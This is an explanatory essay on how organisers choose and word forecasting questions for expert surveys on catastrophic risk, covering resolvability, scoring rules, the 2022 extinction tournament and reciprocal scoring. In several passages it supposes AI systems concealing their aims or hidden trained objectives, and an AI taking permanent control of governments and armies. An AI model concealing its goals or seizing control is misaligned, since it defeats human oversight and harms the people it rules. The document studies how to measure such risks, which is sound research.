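# Criteria for selecting forecasting questions for expert elicitation on catastrophic risk

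## Why surveys on catastrophic risk must choose their questions

Expert elicitation means asking people with relevant knowledge for judgements, usually probabilities, on matters that existing data cannot settle. Risk analysts have used it for earthquakes, volcanoes, climate change and threats to the food supply. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, note that the further ahead people forecast, the less past data help and the more they must rely on expert judgement. Past data help least with catastrophic risks such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or the loss of control over advanced AI, because few or no past cases exist.

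Governments have begun to want estimates of catastrophic risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul all recommend that developers of the most advanced systems assess large-scale risks, but leave the method largely open. They add that the range of possible AI harms is too wide for current risk models to cover. It is also too wide for a survey of experts, since organisers can easily think of hundreds of questions worth asking and the experts will answer a few dozen at best. Criteria for selecting forecasting questions are the standards organisers use to decide which ones to ask.

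### The parts of a forecasting question

The worry "How bad will climate change be?" is too vague to forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) ask more precisely whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100. That is nearly a forecasting question. It has a threshold, a date and a yes-or-no answer, so a forecaster can give a probability, such as 4%.

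The question still lacks resolution criteria, the written rules that decide which answer was correct. These would have to specify whether a family that moves away for six months counts as displaced, whose figures settle the total, and whether deaths in a war that broke out during a drought count as caused by climate change. Operationalisation means turning a vague topic into a question with exact terms, a date and a rule for settling it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, give two reasons for doing this: forecasters who read the same criteria are less likely to answer different questions without noticing, and the organisers can later check who was right.

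The question about 2100 is the ultimate question, the distant and important one that the study is about. Because its answer comes so late, organisers look for nearer questions that bear on it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking about the average global temperature in 2040. An organiser could make this precise by asking "Will the average global temperature in 2040 be more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level?" and naming the dataset that will settle it. The question is a crux for anyone whose forecast for 2100 would change with the answer, even if the temperature is only a reliable warning sign of the outcome and not a cause.

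To find out whether it is a crux, the organiser asks for conditional forecasts: probabilities for one event on the assumption that another does, or does not, happen. Take an invented forecaster who thinks it 40% likely that 2040 will be that warm. If it is, she puts the chance of the 2100 disaster at 7%, and if it is not, at 2%. Writing $U$ for the ultimate question and $C$ for the crux, her numbers have to fit together:

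$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C) = 0.4 \times 0.07 + 0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.04$$

An expert would nearly double her forecast on one answer to a question about the temperature in 2040, and halve it on the other. A colleague who gives 4% in both cases may care a great deal about the temperature in 2040, but the question is not a crux for him.

### Scoring a forecast, and where scoring breaks down

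The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. If 2040 turns out warmer than the threshold, the forecaster who said 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If it does not, she scores (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, put the baseline for chance at 0.5, the figure one gets by adding the squared errors on "yes" and "no" together.)

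The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 40% chance of happening expects a score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24 if she reports 40%. Reporting 10% would raise her expected score to 0.33, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25.

Scoring forecasts for accuracy helps little when the event is in 2100. Forecasters cannot learn from a score that arrives after they die, and the prospect of one will hardly make them more careful. Karger and colleagues cite earlier work by Tetlock in which forecasters made stronger, more theory-driven predictions when feedback on accuracy was far off.

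Questions about human extinction pose a worse problem, because they can be scored only if someone survives, and then the answer is always "no". The lowest forecast therefore always gets the best score. A forecaster who cared only about her score should say zero whatever she believed, so the Brier score no longer rewards honest forecasts. Conditional forecasts have a milder version of this problem, since a forecast that assumes a warm 2040 can be scored only if 2040 is warm.

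Short-run questions can be checked quickly, but their bearing on catastrophic risk can be unclear. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that has run many of the studies in this field, asked its panel how long a task AI systems would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a person would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It is debatable how much a three-hour task should change anyone's estimate of catastrophe. Karger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and they recommend combining questions that will certainly resolve but may not matter much with questions that clearly matter but may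 never resolve cleanly.

### The arithmetic of attention

A set of questions has to fit into the time experts will give. McCaslin and colleagues had 75 questions about AI risk and estimated that judging each one carefully would take about 20 minutes. Judging them all would have taken 25 hours per person, which they rejected as inefficient and too taxing.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the best guide to how much time busy people will spend on a survey. It sends five or six questions roughly every month to computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 339 of whom completed at least one of the first three surveys. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The true figure is probably higher, because the timer stops when a respondent leaves the page, even to look something up. The median member of the public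 spent 29 minutes, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a top record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) spent 90.

At 44 minutes a month, 25 hours of rating would take 34 surveys, or nearly three years. The panel pays experts $166.67 per survey, so paying each expert for all 34 would cost about $5,700. Even though experts were paid, the number who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. With five or six questions in a 44-minute survey, experts have about eight minutes for each, well under half of what McCaslin and colleagues thought a careful rating needed.

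Conditional forecasts further increase the number of questions. Each crux needs two conditional forecasts, one for each answer. An organiser who wants to know how several cruxes act together must ask about every combination of answers, and the number of combinations doubles with each added crux. Four cruxes give 16 scenarios, which a patient forecaster can manage, but ten give 1,024.

### From candidate pool to final set

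The candidate pool is the full set of questions that organisers consider before cutting any. Turning this pool into a finished survey takes up to six steps: gather, operationalise, screen, rate, balance and assign. Some projects return to earlier steps along the way.

Ideas for questions are easy to gather. Murphy and colleagues draw on academic papers, policy reports, prediction platforms, the public writings of leading figures in AI, their own earlier research, an advisory board and suggestions from respondents. Other organisers interview experts and ask what would change their minds. Most of the ideas are topics that still have to be turned into precise questions that can be resolved. McCaslin and colleagues gave this work to staff writers because they thought drafting resolution criteria was a poor use of experts' time and not what experts do best.

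Screening gives every question a quick look so that forecasters can spend more time on a few. Spending one minute on each of 75 questions and then 20 minutes on each of the 13 that remain takes 5 hours and 35 minutes, while spending 20 minutes on all 75 would take 25 hours. Screening may, however, eliminate a question that would have done well on a longer look. In the rating step, forecasters consider the remaining questions carefully, typically by making conditional forecasts from which the organisers can calculate a number for each question.

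If organisers simply sort the questions by that number, the top five may all be versions of the same idea. They therefore balance the set, often by fixing categories beforehand. The AI panel uses five categories, running from inputs such as investment and electricity, through capabilities and adoption, to social impacts and whole scenarios. Karger and colleagues ask for coverage wide enough not to miss a key pathway to disaster, but with few enough questions not to overwhelm the forecasters.

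Finally, organisers must decide which experts answer which questions. When experts cannot answer the whole set, each can answer a random part of it, though each question then gets fewer answers. Organisers can also match questions to experts' specialisms. Bolger and Wright favour tasks that resemble an expert's ordinary professional work, where her experience is a valid guide, and they complain that many studies of expert judgement ignore this.

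### The tournament of 2022

The largest exercise of this kind so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. They forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, at horizons from 2024 to 2100. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

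The Forecasting Research Institute's later *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172 questions in the tournament. Spending twenty minutes on each would take about 57 hours, not including time spent reading and answering other people's arguments. In a comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled that a single first forecast about pandemics took around 90 minutes and that the effort reduced their motivation. Another commenter gave the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. A long question list may therefore change who remains to answer, as well as lowering the quality of the answers.

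According to the same announcement, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. If humanity survives, these forecasts will receive Brier scores of 0.0036 and 0.0001, so a sixfold disagreement will produce a difference of only 0.0035, which can't be calculated until 2100.

The tournament therefore depended on its nearer-term questions, which were chosen informally. McCaslin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the tournament, write that domain experts commented on a draft set in a "relatively unstructured way". They think the comments improved the set but did not show which questions were the most informative.

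Before the tournament, researchers had given little attention to how questions are chosen. Bolger and Wright wrote in 2016 that research on expert elicitation for risk analysis mostly starts from a problem that is already defined and rarely examines how it was defined. Forecasting researchers had worked for years on how to find accurate forecasters and combine their answers, but comparatively little on what to ask them. In March 2022, three months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledged that they had no objective method for checking whether informed observers were picking good early warning signs.

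*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, the most and least worried participants held roughly the same views as when they began. The two groups agreed on many of the short-run questions about AI, and when the first 38 questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Better forecasters could not have solved this problem, because even a perfectly accurate answer to a question with no bearing on extinction gives no reason to change a forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues concluded that the field had to move on from improving forecasts to improving the questions.

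Organisers measure how informative a question is by asking forecasters how much its answer would change their minds. Those replies are themselves forecasts, which may be good or bad, so the older problem partly remains.

### The criteria

Six criteria recur in this work. The first four apply to individual questions, and the other two, representativeness and diversity of coverage, apply to the set as a whole.

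- Resolvability: the degree to which someone can settle the question by its criteria, on time and without dispute.
- Relevance: how closely the question bears on the ultimate question, or on a decision that somebody has to make.
- Informativeness: how much a forecaster can expect the answer to change her forecast of the ultimate question.
- Power to separate opposing views: how much the answer can be expected to change the disagreement between two forecasters.
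- Representativeness: how closely the chosen questions mirror, in proportion, a defined larger population of questions.
- Diversity of coverage: how widely the chosen questions spread over distinct risks, causes and topics, with little duplication.

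## Resolvability and how questions fail it

### The clairvoyance test

The usual check on a question's wording is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future could answer it straight away, without asking what its author meant.

The clairvoyant test comes from the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute, whose consultants interviewed experts and turned their judgements into probabilities. In *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975) explain that a clairvoyant could not state "the price of wheat in 1974" without knowing the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether to give the buying or selling price. They suggested asking for the closing price of durum wheat on June 30, 1975 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding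 Probability Distributions*, updated the example to the closing price of 10,000 bushels of wheat on June 30, 1980. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted the 1975 paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

Both repairs are incomplete, because the 1975 version omits the quantity of wheat and the 1978 version omits the kind, though both details are on the list of things the clairvoyant would need to know. Writers of questions about AI takeover should expect to miss several details, since even the people who devised the test missed one in a question about wheat.

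In a 1967 paper that Howard and Matheson also reprint, Ronald Howard had already used a clairvoyant to calculate how much a company bidding for a contract should pay for information. Learning its rivals' lowest bid was worth 27 times as much as learning its own costs. The clairvoyant could answer both questions equally easily, so passing her test doesn't show that a question is worth asking.

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, applied the test to forecasting tournaments. A question passes his version if it resolves within a set time and leaves little room for debate about who was right. This is stricter than the original test, which covers only the wording. It helps to separate three requirements: clear terms, an available source of evidence, and an answer that someone publishes by the deadline.

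The clairvoyant test checks only whether a question's terms are clear, because a clairvoyant needs no evidence. Suppose organisers ask whether any government will secretly hold a vaccine-resistant strain of smallpox on December 31, 2030. If they defined "vaccine-resistant" carefully, a clairvoyant could answer, but the organisers would have no way to find out. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains how the European Food Safety Authority handles uncertainty, requires a quantity to be observable in principle, with its place, time and units specified. A secret smallpox strain is observable in principle too, so a survey that will score its forecasters also needs questions that its organisers will be able to resolve.

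Evidence can also arrive too late. If organisers ask how much electricity data centres will use in 2030 and plan to award prizes in January 2031, the official figure may still be a year away. Careful writers therefore ask what a named source will have reported by a named date, and they add a rule in case the source closes or changes its method. Checking for such gaps is tedious, and organisers have begun to use language models for some of it.

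### Six common failures

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists six ways a question can fail to capture what its author wanted to know. Ambiguity and underspecification make a question hard to resolve. Spurious resolutions, trivial pathways, badly set thresholds and rewards for dishonesty may give the organisers an undisputed but useless answer.

The guide's examples of ambiguous terms are "hardcoded knowledge" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which some people use for any broadly capable system and others only for one that can match humans at everything. Defining a term can remove the ambiguity, but the choice of definition can change the forecasts greatly. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. They gave a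 50% chance that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance for all human occupations only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so few people would have expected a gap of 69 years. Even slight rephrasing has shifted experts' numerical answers by 4 to 15%, according to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*.

A question is underspecified when its criteria do not cover something that could well happen. Suppose a question resolves "yes" if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. The criteria do not cover an article that finds the software better in a few settings and worse in most, which might happen. Missing background is a related problem, because experts fill it in differently. In one study of *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes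 food poisoning, the organisers described the processing of broiler chickens in detail so that all the experts would have the same conditions in mind. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein add that experts often leave wars, strikes and price controls out of their forecasts because they do not feel responsible for predicting them. The interviewer has to make such assumptions explicit.

A question resolves spuriously when an event satisfies its wording but not its intention. The guide adapts an example from the Good Judgment Project, the team Tetlock helped lead in a US intelligence forecasting tournament. The question was whether an incident in the South China Sea would cause loss of life by 2018. The organisers presumably had a clash between states in mind, but a warship accidentally and fatally running over a fishing boat would have counted. A question about whether the US government would nationalise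 an AI lab might have resolved "yes" if the government had nationalised Ford to save its car business, because Ford had a division working on self-driving cars.

A trivial pathway is an uninteresting cause that largely determines the answer. The guide's example is a question about how little practice the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 would need in 2020. An organiser might ask this to learn how difficult machine learning is in complex environments. But the answer depended mostly on whether OpenAI would build a new player, so an employee who had seen the company's plans could have forecast it better than any machine-learning theorist. Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise restructuring a question if the expert believes their own decisions can affect the outcome. Panellists who work at AI companies will sometimes be in this position.

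Badly set thresholds make the answer obvious or let odd cases decide it. Asking whether global investment in AI research in 2020 will be below $100 trillion is uninformative, because that figure is larger than the world economy. If a question asks when AI will be able to do 100% of jobs, a handful of strange occupations could delay the date by decades. The guide recommends choosing the values that maximise uncertainty, but a threshold in the middle of the plausible range is also where a tiny difference is most likely to decide the answer. Tetlock recalls questions settled by minutes, inches or very small sums of money, and calls these close calls a serious source of noise. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking about several thresholds. For catastrophic risk, they may also prefer a threshold that forecasters think is unlikely to be crossed, if crossing it would be alarming.

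Some questions reward dishonest answers. Extinction questions, for example, favour the lowest forecast. On a platform that accepts nothing below 1%, someone who believes there is a 3% chance that the world will end this year and someone who believes the chance is 0.001% would both score best by entering 1%, so the record would not show their disagreement. Reciprocal scoring attempts to fix this by rewarding people for predicting another group's forecasts. Incentives outside the scoring system can also distort answers. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein mention the sales manager who forecasts low so that he will look good when sales come in higher. At Tetlock's class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod observed that an analyst who is right does fine after saying 95% but becomes the person everybody consults after saying 100%.

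### From a topic to a question

Suppose an organiser's first draft of a question reads "Major progress in interpretability by 2030?" Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's inner workings produce its behaviour. It bears on catastrophic risk because better methods might help researchers detect a model that conceals its aims.

> Will there be major progress in interpretability by 2030?

The clairvoyant would ask what counts as major, who decides, and whether "by 2030" includes the year itself. Two experts who expect the same discoveries could answer 95% and 10%. The question needs a rule for "yes" before anyone can check it for false positives, where it resolves "yes" without the progress the organiser had in mind, or false negatives, where that progress happens but it resolves "no".

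> By December 31, 2030, will a peer-reviewed paper report a method that explains how a leading AI model produces its outputs?

This draft question specifies a date and a kind of evidence, but a paper that explained only how a model adds two-digit numbers could cause a false positive, as could a grand claim that other researchers refuted a year later. A company could cause a false negative by publishing a real breakthrough on its website without peer review, or by keeping it secret. The organiser can avoid some of these problems by asking what the method lets people do.

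> By December 31, 2030, will a published study show that investigators identified the hidden objectives of at least nine out of ten AI models, after another team had trained a different secret objective into each?

Investigators might succeed by chatting with the models until the responses gave the answer away, which would be a false positive because nobody had examined the models' internals. A false positive could also occur if tiny models are easy to interpret but large ones are not. The most likely false negative is that the methods work but nobody bothers to run this particular test.

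> Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2030, will a public report describe a test that meets conditions A, B and C? (A) One team trained a different hidden objective into each of at least ten language models with 100 billion or more parameters. (B) Investigators who could examine the models' internals, but not their training data, identified at least 90% of the objectives. (C) Other investigators, who had equal time but could only talk to the models, identified at most 50%. Three judges, named in advance, will decide by March 31, 2031. If no public report describes a test that meets condition A, they will void the question.

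False positives are still possible, because an objective that a team planted may be easier to find than one that emerged in ordinary training. A false negative could occur if a company ran the test without disclosing the size of its models, or if progress took another form, such as an alarm that detects deception without identifying the model's objective.

The rule for voiding the question spares forecasters from guessing whether anybody will run the test, but teams that fail may not publish. The question would then be void after many failures and resolve "yes" after a success, so an honest forecast would be too optimistic about the methods. If the organiser counts a missing test as a "no", the question can again resolve "no" just because nobody ran the test. She could avoid both problems by paying for the test herself and committing to publish the result.

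The last draft is more than ten times as long as the first and covers much less of the topic. An expert with eight minutes for each question will spend a good part of that time reading.

### What the definition of extinction leaves out

Tetlock repeats a criticism that compares the organisers of forecasting tournaments to the drunk who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. The definitions in the 2022 tournament are open to this criticism. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. It is doubtful, according to the post, that any event in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but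 over decades.

Researchers who study existential risk are usually concerned with more than deaths. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a permanent worldwide tyranny. In a follow-up study on AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's organisers first tried to stay close to Ord's definition. They interviewed experts but could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and the loss of long-term potential was even harder to specify, so they settled on extinction and unrecoverable collapse.

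A question about "unrecoverable dystopia" is hard to resolve partly because people disagree about which societies are dystopias. "Unrecoverable" has a clearer meaning, but a judge in 2100 could not know whether a tyranny would ever end. Extinction is much easier to define, but if it happened, the organisers would have no evidence with which to resolve the question, because nobody would be taking a census even if 4,000 people were still alive.

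Critics reply that the clear definition of extinction leaves out much of the risk. An AI system could take permanent control of the world's governments, armies and factories and leave billions of people alive, and the extinction question would resolve "no". Some of the arguments that forecasters gave for a low risk of extinction do not apply to this outcome. They pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the large effort needed to kill them. But an AI would have little need to kill these people in order to rule. Someone who found the forecasters' argument convincing could, without contradiction, give extinction a 0.4% chance and AI takeover a 30% chance.

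The tournament's forecasts give some idea of how much the definition matters. Its median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction at 3%, so roughly three quarters of the probability of catastrophe is for outcomes that leave more than 5,000 survivors. Neither figure includes a takeover that kills few people.

The organisers answered that their advisers who were worried about AI had expected extinction and collapse to cover enough of the problem, and that the worried participants' forecasts seemed to support this. This defence is fair for that group, whose members mostly expect a hostile AI to be lethal. It is weaker for people who expect humans to lose control but survive. Omitting an outcome that both worried forecasters and sceptics consider possible may also distort a study's estimate of how far apart the two groups are. The organisers agreed that they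 wanted better questions about takeover. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which reports the follow-up study, also covers less extreme outcomes such as large falls in human well-being or population.

One critic suggested that AI systems should count as being in control if they could easily kill or torture humans whenever they wanted to. The organisers thought this was a helpful direction. But even a clairvoyant who knows everything that will happen would find the criterion difficult to apply, because it depends on what would have happened if the systems had wanted something else.

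Clear terms do not guarantee stable answers either. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages. It was 750,000 times lower, at 1 in 15 million, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

### The dispute over the scenario question

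When no measurement captures a concept, organisers can let a panel judge it later and ask forecasters to predict the verdict. Tetlock credits the idea to Drazen Prelec of MIT. For example, forecasters can estimate the chance that a panel of experts will say at the end of next year that Russia has become "more aggressive", even though nobody has an exact definition of the phrase. Karger and colleagues recommend measures based on other people's judgements for topics that are hard to score objectively, including long-range scenarios.

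The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used a variant of this method in its first survey in 2025. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. Respondents then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of progress.

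The average expert answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. The institute reported these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

Bouchard objected in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecast that gives Joe Biden 55% of the vote does not give him a 55% chance of winning. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, developed the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Suppose that an expert believes rapid progress has probability $p$. She expects a share $a$ of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share $b$ to choose it otherwise. Her average expectation for the vote is

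$$pa + (1-p)b$$

With titotal's illustrative figures of 23%, 90% and 20%, the average is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36. The organisers scored this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average, 36%. Under absolute error, it would have been the median, 20%. If she misread the question as a request for her own probability, she would say 23%.

The calculation also works in reverse. If an expert understood the question perfectly, made the same assumptions about the panel and answered 23%, they would think the probability of rapid progress was only (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%.

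Bouchard's other analogy is less damaging to the organisers. She imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so she thinks a forecaster who considers an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%. But if answers are scored by squared error, he should answer 51%, his probability of an eruption. Vote shares can stand in for probabilities when the voters are sure to agree and be right, as volcanologists would be about an eruption.

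People are unlikely to agree on whether an AI scenario has come true. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, said that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, while Bouchard thought it described something close to AGI. Bouchard also complained that respondents had no option for a world in which progress stalled. Murphy replied that such a world would still match "slow" best, and agreed that the report should have said "best matching" when it gave the results.

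There is good evidence that people misread the question. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had answered it, said he thought it asked for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. The report contained the same confusion. According to titotal, its main text treated the answers as probabilities of rapid progress and a footnote described them as probabilities about the panel's choice, but the survey had asked for percentages of panellists. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what respondents had to estimate.

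The organisers asked about votes because they wanted to score the forecasts, and in 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger gave the example of a stubborn panellist, Bob, who will choose "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' votes separates his opinion from theirs and lets researchers reward him for accuracy. titotal answered that a single number cannot separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. A forecast of 50% might come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panellists choose at random.

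By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the results, since several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the criticism did not undermine the report as a whole. But the misreported question was one of the few among 18 that dealt with AI progress in general, and correcting the description of the answers cannot show which question each respondent had in mind.

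titotal suggests splitting it up. Respondents would first give their own probability for each scenario. They would then estimate the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panellists who will recognise rapid progress if it happens. Organisers could score the predictions about the panel. They could never score the direct question, which fails the clairvoyance test because nothing in it determines who decides what counts as "rapid". titotal would ask it anyway, because what the experts themselves believe about AI progress is what most readers want to know.

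## Relevance when the important answer comes too late

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock list the trade-off between rigour and relevance first among ten challenges in forecasting existential risk. Questions about next year can all be scored, but an organiser who asked nothing else might learn nothing about catastrophe. Asking only questions that nobody can score, like the direct one titotal suggests, would leave the organiser no way to reward careful work.

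Their remedy is a portfolio that contains both kinds of question, though they do not say how many of each to include.

The quick questions are meant to cover clusters of early warning signs. In 2015, experts considered a scenario in which AI disrupts white-collar work by about 2040 and nominated three signs that should correlate strongly with that outcome but weakly with each other. The weak correlation matters because a forecaster who already knows that law firms have stopped hiring trainees learns little more from hearing that accountancy firms have done the same.

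A portfolio does not make the slow questions easier to score, and in the 2022 tournament, scores on the quick questions did not show which forecasters to believe about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore add another way of scoring, which they call a silver standard because it compares forecasts with other people's judgements rather than with outcomes.

### How reciprocal scoring works

The silver standard they favour is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues set out in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them at random into two teams that cannot communicate. Teammates share research and argue, then each predicts the other team's median forecast. The organisers can calculate both medians the same day and pay each forecaster more the closer her prediction was to the other team's median. They then treat the medians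 as estimates of the answer to the original question.

Suppose the question is whether humans will be extinct by 2100, and the other team's median is 3%. A forecaster who said 4% has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who said zero, the safest answer under the Brier score, has a squared error of 0.0009.

But the rules reward forecasters for agreeing, and they can agree on an inaccurate answer. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope that the most accurate answer will be a Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they have to coordinate without talking. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to give.

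### When honesty pays

Karger, Monrad and colleagues give an example of the danger in rewarding agreement. Three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Once they all say zero, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone, so the scheme could reward three people who did no work.

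The lazy outcomes disappear if Anna always does the work and the others know that someone like her is taking part, even if they don't know who. Everyone must also expect careful work to lead to the same answer, and the prize must be worth the effort. Bob then has to do the modelling himself or lose the prize.

A more general model covers any number of forecasters. Call the true answer $\theta$. A forecaster who puts in effort $e$ obtains an estimate $\theta_i$ that is correct on average and has variance $1/e$, so more work means less noise. Her payoff from submitting the forecast $f$ is

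$$U = -\alpha(f-\theta)^2 - \pi(f-\bar f)^2 - C(e)$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average of everyone's forecasts, $\alpha$ is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, $\pi$ is the size of the prize and $C(e)$ is the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is

$$f = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\pi}\,E[\theta \mid \theta_i] + \frac{\pi}{\alpha+\pi}\,E[\bar f \mid \theta_i]$$

This is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she expects the others to say. The others' estimates are also correct on average, so her own estimate is her best guess at both quantities, and she reports it however large the prize is. The prize affects only how hard she works. If each unit of effort costs $c$, her best choice is $e = \sqrt{(\alpha+\pi)/c}$, so the organiser has to quadruple $\alpha+\pi$ to halve the variance of her estimate.

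The proof requires that forecasters start with no shared idea of the answer. If they have all read the same published estimate, each will expect the others to stay near it, and so have a reason to stay nearer to it than her own research warrants. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives a similar example from a game in which two strangers win points for labelling a picture identically. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player is more likely to write that.

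Private knowledge is therefore a weakness of the method. Its designers recommend large teams to address this. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read the article should use it. But the teams in the designers' tournament had about a dozen members, and a team of 12 has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of missing the article.

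Forecasters may also imitate a bias they expect in the other team. Someone who believes the other team are China hawks obsessed with biological war will do best by predicting the numbers such hawks would give. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would prevent this by using superforecasters, who are known for accuracy and whose politics are hard to guess. This would be difficult with AI experts, many of whom have published their estimates of the risk. To discourage laziness and collusion, the three researchers suggest requiring forecasters to contribute visibly to team debates, hiding who is on which team and using more than two teams.

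### Two tests of the method

In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases in New York, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. They told 423 people that the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100, and told 428 that the money would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. They told the other 433 that a lottery would decide the winners.

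The researchers standardised the errors so that the lottery group's mean was zero and lower scores were better. The median score was −0.53 with rewards for accuracy, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), unlike the difference between reciprocal scoring and the lottery (p = 0.001). Participants also gave a range for each quantity. When the researchers scored the whole range, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewards for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03) but still better than the lottery (−0.32).

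Reciprocal scoring thus reduced accuracy only slightly, but this was an easy case. Lehmann points out that the participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel rather than each other's, and they had good reason to think the panel was more accurate than they were. They were also told that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, so nobody had to worry that the other side was guessing lazily. The questions also resolved within four weeks and came with links to past data, unlike questions about extinction.

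The results suggest that people responded to the incentive by trying to be accurate. The median reciprocal forecast for earthquakes was 133, close to the 130 from those rewarded for accuracy and far from the superforecasters' 180. The participants evidently had no special insight into the panel's forecasts.

In a second study, two teams did predict each other's forecasts. In August 2020, about two dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, as things stood and under each of 13 policies. The two teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average.

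### When both teams are wrong

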